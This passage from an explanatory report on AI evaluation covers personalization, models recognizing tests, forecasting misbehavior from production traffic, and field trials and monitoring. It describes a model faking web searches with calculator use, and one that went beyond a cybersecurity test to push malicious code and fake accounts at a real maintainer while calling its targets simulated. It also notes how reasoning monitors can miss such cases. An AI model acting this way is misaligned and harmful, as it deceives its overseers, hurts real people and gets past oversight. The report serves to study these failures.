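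Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, such as restaurants, films or companies. On all nine, the replies varied more among real accounts than through the API. When the prompt asked for companies, for example, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's replies but 35% of those from users' accounts.

The other four prompts came from benchmarks, two from MMLU and two from a set of questions about ethics. On one of the MMLU questions, all four answer options appeared across users' accounts, including some that never appeared through the API. However, the researchers chose these questions because the models' answers to them already varied, so the four prompts can't show how often an account's history changes an answer.

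In one study, researchers ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users, adding either a past conversation from WildChat or a short user profile to each prompt. Scores varied among the simulated users by about as much as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with past conversations added that it hadn't given in ten runs of the plain question. Some of these new answers would have appeared without the added conversations, because an answer that a model gives 10% of the time has about a 23% chance of being absent from one set of ten runs and present in the next.

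Another weakness of the comparison with real accounts is that the chat window differs from the API in more than the user's history. For instance, the company may add its own instructions, so some of the variation that looks like personalization may come from the product. Comparing each user's account with a new, empty account in the same chat window would separate the two effects.

The study was also limited to 13 prompts because volunteers dropped out of longer surveys in pilot tests.

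### Recognizing a test

A model may also be able to detect that an artificial query is a test. If it then behaves differently, its score describes its behavior in tests and not in use. The evidence that models can detect tests is much stronger than the evidence that they behave differently as a result.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each one came from a test. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 for nine earlier models, and up to 0.95 on transcripts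 in which a model used tools.

The models' ratings may depend partly on features that have little to do with testing. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. About 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations was explained by which model wrote the transcript, when ideally none would be.

Li and colleagues also point out that a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, trained on the internal activity of six models, could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This suggests that the information is present in the models, but doesn't show that they use it.

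Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give better evidence for the second step. In several studies that Li and colleagues cite, researchers strengthened or suppressed the activity associated with recognizing a test, and this changed the models' behavior on safety tests. Recognizing a test can therefore affect behavior, at least in those models and on those tests.

The effect of recognizing a test probably depends on what the test is about. A model that recognizes an exam question has no obvious reason to answer it differently. But a model that recognizes a test of whether it will deceive someone may behave better than usual because it is being observed, or worse because nothing in the test is real.

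### Tests built from production conversations

Building a test from real conversations can make it harder to recognize. *WildChat* and similar sets sample users' queries from logs. OpenAI goes further by using its own recent traffic to predict how a model will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes cutting off a conversation with an older model after one of the user's messages and having the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

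To find out whether this made tests harder to recognize, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. They also measured how often the model that wrote the replies reasoned about how someone might be checking or grading it.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| New replies to real conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
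| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| SWE-Bench (software tasks) | 100% | 29.06% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |

The two columns show why recognition and behavior need separate measurements. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every AIME problem as a test, but it seldom reasoned about oversight while solving one. It reasoned about oversight in most of the scheming tests, which were no easier to identify.

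The classifier relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file called solution.py. So rewriting a real query to stand alone, or adding instructions about the form of the answer, makes it easier to score but may also make it look like a test.

The researchers predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show each kind of misbehavior before they looked at how it had behaved in use. Across this and two earlier releases, predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, with the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories. It was more useful for the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it had the smaller error in eight.

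The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, including how tools respond, rather than to changes in what people asked. Genuine queries therefore weren't enough for an accurate forecast here.

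The method also generates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. It leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. And like any random sample, it can easily miss rare failures.

Outsiders can't repeat the work with the same data because, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers. The team therefore tried WildChat as a public substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat can still give a rough idea of which problems are common, even though its conversations are several years old and come from people using much weaker models.

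### When evidence that a target is real makes no difference

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas".

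The obvious explanation for the attack is that Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They summarized the original run up to just before the attack and edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

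With about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it went on attacking just as often. Even with 16 edits giving evidence that someone would get hurt, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would have scored well on a benchmark question about whether such an attack was acceptable. It failed only in the middle of a long task, a situation that neither a log nor a table of questions would normally include. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear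 in only three models.

The replay doesn't rule out that the model's belief about the target played a part, because the replay was itself a simulation and the model may have picked up signs of that. While attacking, Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated, usually for bad reasons. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model may have been reasoning toward the conclusion that let it finish the task. If so, its answer to a direct question may not match the assumption it acted on.

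Good behavior is just as hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in this experiment, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. The researchers think this may explain part of the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the result.

### Field trials and monitoring

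A field trial gives a system to people who need it and measures what happens to them. The university could offer its chatbot to a random half of its students and leave the rest with the ordinary search page, then compare how many in each group applied for a scholarship on time. The result would reflect everything between the student's need and the outcome, including follow-up questions, misunderstandings and students who give up. Random assignment would also prevent a biased comparison, since students who choose to use a chatbot may already be better organized.

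Such a trial needs a lot of people. Suppose that 80% of students apply on time with the search page and the university hopes for 85% with the chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15)/0.05² ≈ 900

students in each group. Students also talk to one another. If those with the chatbot pass on what they learn, the difference between the groups will shrink, and the university will underestimate the chatbot's effect.

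Consent and privacy make outcomes even harder to measure. To know whether a student applied on time, a university has to link conversations or accounts to student records, which is more intrusive than reading anonymous queries. Students who agree to this may differ from those who refuse, and students who know someone is watching may ask different questions.

Trials are also slow. The medical trial finished collecting data in October 2024 and appeared in print in February 2026, and by then newer models had replaced the ones it tested. A university could get its own results faster, but scholarship deadlines come only once or twice a year, and the chatbot's developer may update the model in the meantime.

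The most serious drawback is that users are exposed to the model's failures. Bean and colleagues used invented scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and they recommend moving toward more realistic conditions only once models succeed in this kind of experiment. A university can likewise begin with a small group and with questions where a mistake would do little harm. But a small group is unlikely to reveal a failure that affects one student in a thousand.

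Monitoring after release can find such failures and show when users' questions or the system's behavior change. OpenAI repeats its measurements on real traffic after a release to check its forecasts. Its researchers learned this way that calculator hacking was about 20 times as common as they had forecast, but users had already been receiving those replies. Monitoring can also limit the damage. In the AISI incident, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system, and staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes. They soon found the malicious code and stopped the tests.

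A monitor can detect only the problems it is designed to detect, and only in the records it covers. When Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for break-ins to real systems, the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and a later check of those runs found another incident. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may also let an attack pass because the model writes that its target is simulated. A monitor that reads only conversations can't determine whether a student found the right room or gave up and closed the window.
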